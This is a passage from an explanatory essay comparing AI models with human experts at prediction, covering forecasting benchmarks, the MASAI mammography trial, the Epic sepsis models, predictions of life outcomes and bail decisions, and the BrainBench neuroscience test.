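The models showed no improvement on this measure between 2024 and May 2026. The evidence about people is weaker. It comes from a single round, and the 95% interval for the difference between people and models on the same 56 questions ran from 0.004 to 0.177. The finding about models applies mainly to those FRI ran itself. Systems from outside developers, which often search the web, averaged 0.004, but most of that came from one round. The preprint doesn't give a separate figure for Cassi's system.

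Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters beat the market. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s.

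This is weak evidence of better judgment. If the market gave the cut 92%, being certain improved the superforecasters' Brier score by only 0.0064. The central bank makes about eight such decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen. The AI was also backtested, although the newspaper took steps to prevent leakage.

### Questions that ForecastBench leaves out

Policymakers often want a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins the next election. Early rounds of ForecastBench came close to this by asking forecasters for the chances that both, only one, and neither of two events would happen. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130.

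The superforecasters did not answer the questions about combinations of events, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their forecasts for the individual events as if the events were unrelated. For instance, forecasts of 20% for a recession and 60% for a stock market record would give a 12% chance of both, which is probably too high because recessions tend to push share prices down. Even with this handicap, the superforecasters scored 0.076.

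That result concerns models from 2024. Astral Codex Ten, reporting on conversations with FRI staff, describes a later FRI test in which AI systems again did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and were preparing a new benchmark.

A correct conditional forecast may not tell policymakers what a decision would cause. Suppose a weak economy makes voters turn against the government. The economy is then more likely to be bad after the opposition wins, even if the opposition does it no harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had won, so an ordinary forecasting contest can't score predictions about how the election result affects the economy. FRI is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change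 one decision and see how the outcome differs.

Most of ForecastBench's long-range questions have no outcomes yet. The three-year forecasts from the first round come due in July 2027, and the ten-year forecasts in July 2034. Developers will have replaced the systems that made these forecasts long before then.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether a forecaster can write a good question. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems wrote questions that depended on nonexistent data or left unclear what would count as a "yes".

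Forecasts of AI progress may be a special case. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human forecasters and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and a single underestimate of the pace of AI could explain many of the errors. But if the usual method of starting from past rates of change fails in this field, an AI system could match the superforecasters and still be badly wrong.

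## When do medical models predict as well as doctors?

Models have matched or beaten doctors most convincingly at detecting disease that is already present, especially cancer in breast X-rays. Their record at predicting future illness is weaker. When outside researchers tested a sepsis model used by hundreds of US hospitals, it did much worse than its developer had reported. The developer has since released a better version, but most of its alarms are still false.

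The evidence varies in quality. Many studies use a retrospective image set, a collection of old scans with diagnoses already on file, and in some of these studies radiologists read the scans again for the test. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI beat radiologists who reread standard mammograms, with a pooled AUC of 0.87 against their 0.81. But AI did only about as well as the radiologists' original readings, made during routine screening. Radiologists may do worse in a test because the mix of cases is unusual and no patient depends on the answer. Comparing AI with the original readings can favour the radiologists, though, because if a radiologist missed a tumour and nobody found it later, the study will count an AI's correct alarm as an error.

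In external validation, a stronger test, researchers run the finished model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. This can reveal distribution shift, but not whether patients benefit. To learn that, researchers need a randomized trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have had randomized trials.

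### The Swedish mammography trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could replace many second readings without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

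In the study by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, which made up roughly a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then looked at the areas the program had marked as suspicious. Under the protocol, they were to recall the women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the program was obviously wrong.

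| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The number of false alarms hardly changed.

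The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. These tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found a rate 12% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The investigators had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, so the AI-supported procedure narrowly passed the non-inferiority test, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

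Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Since random assignment should give the two groups similar numbers of women with cancer, most of the extra 76 were probably tumours that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is called overdiagnosis.

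The extra detections also raise the measured sensitivity, because the calculation includes only diagnosed cancers. If AI had found only the 11 tumours that would otherwise have become interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%, not 80.5%. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should provide better evidence, because a group whose tumours doctors found early should have fewer tumours in those rounds.

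At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial can't show how Transpara would perform alone. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. Sixteen radiologists did all the readings at one unit in Malmö, using images from one make of scanner, so the results may differ elsewhere.

### Language models and emergency patients

Language models can now attempt to diagnose emergency patients from their complaints, history and test results, as doctors do. This is a broader task than that of a mammography program, which is used to answer one question about one type of image. According to Medical Brief, Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues compared a preview version of OpenAI's o1 with doctors in a study published in *Science* in April 2026.

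*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that part of the study used 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Journals choose such cases because they are difficult and instructive, so performance on them is weak evidence of performance on ordinary patients. The model's training data may also have included some of these cases.

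The other part avoided both problems. The researchers randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department, 76 according to M3 Global Research. They asked the model for a diagnosis at three points: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is (triage); after a doctor's first examination; and on admission to the hospital. The model used only the health records that existed at each point, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Two experienced physicians also gave diagnoses, and the evaluation was blinded.

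An AI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency room cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* adds that the gap was widest at triage, when the least information was available, and that the model reached 81.6% at admission.

The difference between 67% and 55% is nine of the 76 patients. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 4 points in the physicians' favour to 27 in the model's. The true interval is probably narrower because both sides diagnosed the same patients, but the result is still closer to parity than to the "superhuman" ability that the researchers claimed in their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). They dropped that word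 from the published title. However, o1 was an old model by the time the study came out, and in the older studies that Takita and colleagues pooled, expert physicians were well ahead.

The model and the doctors worked from the same written records. This made the comparison fair but narrow, because doctors normally see and question the patient. The model depended on staff who had already decided what to ask and record. Its advantage at triage is therefore more impressive than its score at admission, when the notes contain more of the doctors' own reasoning.

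Listing possible diagnoses is also only part of a doctor's job. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Brodeur points out that a model might name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. He and his colleagues want clinical trials before hospitals rely on such models.

### Why most alarms can be false

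Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and 1% of the people who take it have the disease. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results, about 8%, are correct.

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). In general,

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

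where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. If 20% of them had it, the same test would have a PPV of 69%. A model can therefore work well for patients whom a specialist already suspects of having a disease and produce mostly false alarms in the general population, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity. The test in the example is still good at ruling the disease out, since only about 1 in 900 people with a negative result is ill.

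For a rare disease, specificity matters most. In MASAI's AI group, fewer than 1% of the women screened had cancer, but about 30% of those recalled did. If the specificity had been 90% instead of 98.5%, about 5,300 healthy women would have been recalled instead of 772, and 6% of the recalled women would have had cancer.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, the body reacts so severely to an infection that its organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that gives every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. If the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses, staff get an alert.

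Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test of it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published one in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

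At the hospital's threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, Fierce Healthcare reported. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and the patient developed sepsis in 843 of them, for a PPV of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, so it had few chances to help by catching patients whom doctors had overlooked.

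The result also held outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and got an AUC of 0.65. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one of these studies, which covered nine hospitals and found that the model did worse in those with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses at once.

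### When the model follows the doctor

Singh attributes the gap between Epic's figures and his own to Epic's decision to define the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, so it failed to flag the cases that doctors overlooked.

Treatment can also make a model's alert look early when it is late. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the patient's record, and at 9:15 the model, which counts antibiotics as a sign of risk, raises its score and sends an alert. At 11:00 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who measures the time from the alert to 11:00 will credit the model with 105 minutes of warning, although the alert came 15 minutes after the doctor acted.

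This is a form of leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured it by scoring Epic's first model three times on the same 77,582 hospital stays, leaving out more of the later predictions each time.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
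| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. At least one of these orders came before the formal onset of sepsis in 85% of the patients who developed it. Before any such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its alerts were correct 5% of the time, about what random alerts would have achieved, because 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

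Part of the drop may come from the method. Each patient's score was the highest one in the period examined, so a longer period gave more chances for a high score. Patients with sepsis often had only a few hours of scores before the first order, while others could have days. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model in other ways had published evidence of better patient outcomes. An alert could improve outcomes by speeding up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, so better outcomes don't show that the model recognizes sepsis before doctors do.

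### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees in place of the original formula, a type of weighted sum, and hospitals can refit it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that the revision also addressed earlier concerns about the method, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor. They tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had refitted the new one.

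| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the formal onset of sepsis | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

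These lead times may be overestimates. Staff could see the alerts, so if an alert led a doctor to order a blood culture, the data would show that the model detected sepsis before the doctor did. The study's definition of sepsis also requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can make a patient more likely to meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model came into use. They also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the patients met the definition within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available.

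Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model at three Boston-area hospitals while it ran silently, so its alerts could not affect the results. They scored it in two ways. The usual way takes one score per hospital stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

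The second method tests the model from the position of a nurse, who doesn't know when sepsis will begin. Every hour, the researchers took the patient's recent score and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. This method counts an alert two days too early as false, while the first method ignores it if the patient later develops sepsis.

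The same change made less difference in Wong and colleagues' study, where the AUC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. This may be partly because the Boston hospitals used the general version of the model without refitting it. Even so, staff at the four health systems would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts for a while after the first one. In Boston, muting them for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm often caused a later, correct one to be muted. A hospital therefore has to test the alert rules along with the model.

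No doctors in these studies were asked for a probability of sepsis, so the studies use a doctor's first order as a stand-in for a forecast and can't show directly who predicts better. A survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* suggests that doctors are hard to beat. After reading summaries of eight real cases, 153 clinicians would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the formal onset of sepsis. The median warning in the Boston study came two hours before onset. Sepsis was easier to suspect in the survey than on a busy ward, because the cases were chosen for having it. Still, a model that warns before the formal onset does not necessarily warn before a doctor would suspect sepsis.

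### Risk over decades

This problem affects long-run forecasts less, because nobody is yet treating a disease that will begin in ten years. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko et al., 2025) introduced Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of a language model to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. It takes a person's past diagnoses in order, with the age at each one, where a language model would take words. It also uses sex, body mass, smoking and drinking.

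The researchers trained the model on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. On other participants, its AUC averaged about 0.76, and it predicted many diseases about as well as models built for a single disease. It predicted illnesses that follow a regular course, such as some cancers, more accurately than mental illness or complications of pregnancy. A standard blood-sugar test predicted diabetes better than the model did.

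Delphi-2M's average AUC was about 0.67 when it was tested, without refitting, on 1.9 million people in Denmark. The model was trained on UK Biobank volunteers, who are healthier and less ethnically diverse than the British population. They joined in middle age or later, so the model has learned little about illness in young people. The study compared Delphi-2M with other risk models, but not with doctors' forecasts.

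### Where medical models have held up

Mammography is unusually well suited to prediction by a model. The input is an image taken in much the same way for every woman, before anyone has decided whether she is ill. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a radiologist checks the image before a false alarm reaches the patient. In sepsis, the input is a medical record that increasingly reflects what doctors already suspect, the definition of the disease depends partly on how they treat it, and each false alarm interrupts someone.

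Local data helped the second Epic model, but its accuracy still varied between hospitals that had all refitted it. The model caught 60% of sepsis cases with a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Before relying on such a model, a hospital needs to run it on its own patients without showing staff the results, and count the alarms at its planned threshold, including only predictions made before staff had acted. Even a good result wouldn't show whether patients do better with the model. MASAI could address that question for AI screening because it randomly assigned women to be screened with or without AI.

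## How well can anyone predict what a person will do?

People and models are both usually not very accurate at predicting events in a person's life, such as losing a job, having a child or committing a crime. Complex models have often done little better than formulas that use only a few facts. A modest improvement can still matter when officials make thousands of decisions. One study of bail in New York estimated that an algorithm could greatly reduce jailing without increasing missed court dates.

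### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues ran a contest to find out how predictable lives are. They used data from a long-running study of more than 4,000 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Many of the parents were unmarried. Researchers had interviewed the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9, and had later added tests, home visits, and interviews with the child and a teacher. Each family's record had about 13,000 variables.

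The teams had to use these records to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two were about the child: school grades and "grit", a measure of perseverance based on four survey questions. The other four were whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, whether the parent was laid off and whether the parent took part in job training. The organizers withheld the outcomes of some families and scored every team on how well it predicted them.

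The measure was R², a skill score that compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average outcome for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than the average scores 0. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 160 teams made very accurate predictions. Salganik said in an interview with Maffeo and Rudin that the best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and close to 0 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A linear formula using four variables chosen by an expert in the field did almost as well as the winners.

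Accuracy alone would have hidden this failure. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data were evicted. Someone who predicted "no eviction" for every family would therefore be right about 94% of the time, even though their predictions would have an R² slightly below zero.

The Challenge had no human forecasters, but research on hiring gives a rough idea of how people compare. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between prediction and outcome. In the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, formulas predicted job performance about that well, explaining about a fifth of the variation, while experts explained less than a tenth.

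### Nearly 500 more outcomes

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested whether the organizers had happened to choose six unusually difficult outcomes. For each of 484 outcomes from the same study, they fitted up to 15,160 models, chose the best method on one part of the data and scored it on another. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen method did no better than predicting the average.

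They also compared each chosen method with a formula that used only one fact. The median improvement in R² was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was only 0.06.

| Outcome at age 15 | R², chosen method | R², one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Main caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Child diagnosed with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
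| Child gets free or cheap school lunches | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Height seems to be an exception because the simple formula's single fact was the child's sex. Adding the child's height at age 9, relative to other children, raised the formula's R² to the same 0.62. Most of the outcomes in the table change slowly, so a model can predict them well from their values a few years earlier.

The study is a preprint, and so far it has used only half the families. It used standard methods, not newer models such as TabPFN, which developers train in advance on many tables of data. But for the five outcomes that both studies covered, its results were close to those of the Challenge's winners, who had tailored their models to each outcome. Cantrell and colleagues also note that social services often predict events only weeks or months ahead, which may be easier than predicting six years ahead.

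### Who will have a child?

A more recent contest had much more data. In 2024, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information from 2020 or earlier. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. All the teams could use a survey that included questions about health, relationships and plans for children, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Twelve teams also worked with government registers of income, jobs, housing and family ties for the whole age group, nearly 6 million people.

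The contest used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of "yes" predictions that are correct:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity).

| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new child whom the model identified | 66% | 64% |
| "Yes" predictions that were correct | 91% | 55% |
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

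One of the register entries was based on life2vec, a model that Savcisens and colleagues introduced in 2024. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a move or a new job, much as Delphi-2M treats a medical history. Another team wrote out people's histories in ordinary language and trained a language model on them. Both entries scored 0.57, slightly below the winner, which used an established method that combines many decision trees.

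F1 scores tend to be higher when the event is more common, and births were more common in the survey sample (22%) than in the registers (15%). But when the organizers tested both winning models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error, even though the register model had learned from about 4 million cases.

Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A formula based on those answers alone scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey models beat it, even though the models also had those answers.

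Formulas using basic demographic facts, such as age and number of children, did much worse than the winners, scoring 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers. Part of this gap may come from different thresholds. The formulas predicted a birth only if its probability was at least 50%, while several teams tuned their thresholds to maximize the F1 score.

### Why lives are hard to predict

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study behind the Challenge to learn why life outcomes are hard to predict. Their earlier working paper combines the interviews with a standard way of splitting prediction error into two parts, as with the expected Brier score. One part is the model's failure to learn the best prediction from its data, which more cases or a better method can reduce. The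 other is the variation among people who look identical in the data, which no method can remove without new facts. Those facts may have gone unrecorded, or they may concern events that haven't happened yet, such as a car accident three years later.

Having too few cases could explain some of the error in the Challenge, where models had to find patterns in 13,000 variables using only a few thousand families. This explanation is less convincing for the Dutch results, because when Sivak and colleagues trained the winning register model on increasingly large samples, it improved little after about 100,000 people. A different type of model might make better use of millions of cases, but life2vec and the language model did not.

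The evidence that unrecorded facts matter is stronger. Adding the register model's predictions to the best survey model raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available, so each source held useful information that the other model lacked. Unusual information may help too. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. That study covered only one generation in one country.

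Researchers can estimate part of the role that chance plays in births. If a couple trying for a baby has a 3% chance each month of a conception that leads to a birth, and they need to conceive in roughly the first 27 months to have the child within three years, their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.97²⁷, or about 56%. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the couple's plans and fertility could not predict the outcome better than by giving that probability.

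Sivak and colleagues simulated this process for a whole population, including miscarriages and failed contraception. They assumed everyone's plans were known and never changed, then measured how well a model could predict the simulated births. Its F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending mainly on how many births result from failed contraception. The real models scored well below these ranges, so biological chance explains only part of their error. The rest could come from missing facts or from other kinds of chance, such as the end of a relationship.

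In the Challenge, different models tended to fail on the same families, and the size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) concludes that some individuals are intrinsically hard to predict, but the result doesn't show this, because all the teams had the same data. If the survey had left out one important fact about those families, the teams would also have failed on the same ones. Sara McLanahan, who led the study of the families, said it was too early to know whether luck played a major role or social scientists were missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

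### Volunteers against a crime score

Many US courts use scores that estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. One of the most widely used tools, COMPAS, turns a defendant's answers to 137 questions into a score from 1 to 10, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment that seemed to show such tools were unnecessary. They recruited 400 people online, showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

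*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on the three other datasets they tried. The gap was especially large when participants, unlike those in the original experiment, were not told after each answer whether they had been right. The algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions contained more risk factors.

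Immediate feedback can raise people's accuracy without making them any better at telling which defendants will commit a violent crime. Suppose 10% of defendants go on to commit one, but a participant expects 40% to. If she picks 40% at random, she will be right 58% of the time. After feedback on a few dozen cases, she may notice that "no" is nearly always correct. If she then says "no" every time, she will be right 90% of the time, even though she still can't tell which defendants are dangerous.

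The short descriptions also helped people because someone had already selected a few relevant facts, so participants had less opportunity to give weight to irrelevant ones. A judge has a longer file and learns months later, if ever, what a defendant did. Lin and colleagues' harder conditions are therefore closer to real courts, although their participants were not judges either. *Psychological AI* cites the original result as evidence that COMPAS can't predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers. Given the second study, the evidence supports that claim only when people get short descriptions and immediate feedback.

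### Bail and the missing outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until the trial or must pay bail, which often means jail for people who can't afford it. The decision depends partly on a forecast of whether the defendant will return to court or commit a crime in the meantime. It is hard to tell whether an algorithm forecasts this better than judges do, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since a judge's choices determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

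Suppose a judge sees 200 young defendants with no previous convictions. She releases the 100 who have relatives in court to vouch for them, and 10 of those miss their trial. She jails the other 100, 30 of whom would have missed theirs. The court's database doesn't record whether relatives came, so an algorithm trained on the released defendants will give all 200 a risk of 10%. It might recommend releasing them all, and a researcher who assumed that the jailed defendants were like the released ones would expect 20 to miss court, when in fact 40 would. The judge's caution would look like a mistake because the fact she relied on was missing from the data.

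Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City. They used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Chance largely determines which judge gets a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar groups of defendants.

In a simplified example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 miss court. The researchers know what all of the lenient judge's 90 did after release, so they don't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. They have the algorithm pick the 10 of those 90 with the highest predicted risk, as if to jail them too. If 7 of those 10 missed court, the remaining 80 include 11 who did. The algorithm and the strict judge would each have jailed 20 people, but the algorithm would have had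 three fewer missed court dates.

The method can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges did. It also assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at using facts that the database lacks. If the lenient judges were better, the 90 people they released would be an unusually safe group, and the judges' skill would be mistaken for the algorithm's.

To estimate the effect of a full change of policy, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on the outcomes of similar people who were released. In their simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. Such gains were possible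 in the simulation while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. These estimates assume that courts follow the algorithm, but in practice judges can override a score.

A policy can improve a great deal even if predictions about individuals stay poor, so these large gains are consistent with the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if all were released, and there is room to jail 200. If a quarter of the people judges jail would have missed court, 100 of those released will miss it. If using the algorithm raises that share to 40%, only 70 will, which is 30% fewer. Even then, 120 of the 200 people jailed would have come to court if released.

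### Does a good prediction justify a decision?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about the person based on that prediction. They call this "predictive optimization" and argue that accuracy alone can't justify it. They found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and child protection. They list seven flaws, including low accuracy, that they consider widespread and hard to fix.

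Another flaw is that a correct forecast may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose a college can afford a tutor for one student. Eva has an 80% chance of dropping out, which tutoring would lower to 78%. Finn has a 40% chance, which tutoring would lower to 15%. A perfectly calibrated model would rank Eva first, but tutoring would help Finn far more. To choose well, the college needs to know how much tutoring would help each student, which a forecast of who will drop out doesn't show. A bail decision can even cause what the court wants to prevent. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which higher bail increased the likelihood of reoffending.

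A model may also predict the wrong thing. A tool from the health company Optum was meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted their healthcare costs. People with poor access to care can have low costs even when they are very ill. COMPAS has a similar weakness because its data records new arrests, and police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime.

People judged by these systems also need a way to challenge decisions, but handling challenges takes staff time and so reduces the savings that developers advertise. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, who had no effective way to correct the data. A forecast can also create bad incentives. One proposal would have given donated kidneys to the patients expected to gain the most years of life, which would have given patients a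 better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues would presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows how a system avoids the flaws.

The obvious reply is that human decisions should meet the same standard. Judges also jail people for what they might do, and most of the objections apply to them too. High bail has the same effect on a defendant whether a judge or a formula recommended it. An interviewer's idea of a good employee may be as poor a stand-in for job performance as any measure in a database, and nobody can check it. If Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates are even half right, keeping the present system means jailing many people for no gain in safety or court attendance, and a rule that demands proof only for the algorithm ignores that harm.

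This reply is convincing when a decision requires a forecast and the only question is who should make it. It doesn't settle whether the decision should depend on a forecast about the individual. A college could instead offer tutoring to everyone who asks, and a hospital could give more weight to time on the waiting list. People also still need a way to appeal. A defendant can question a judge's stated reasons, even if they aren't always the real ones, but the formula behind COMPAS is a trade secret. Different judges also make different mistakes, while a mistake in one formula can affect every court that uses it.

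## Can models predict scientific results before the experiment?

Most experiments measure an average over many people, animals or test items, and averages are easier to predict than how one person's life will go. Language models now predict the results of some experiments about as well as scientists do, and in one neuroscience test they did much better. Other models predict the structures of proteins and crystals by the million, far faster than laboratories can check them. Biologists use the protein predictions every day, but chemists still dispute the value of the crystal predictions.

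### Picking the real abstract

The best-known test in neuroscience, BrainBench, comes from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Each of its 200 main questions shows two versions of an abstract from the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. One is the original. In the other, a neuroscientist has changed the result, for instance from "increases" to "decreases", but not the background or methods. The test-taker has to pick the original.

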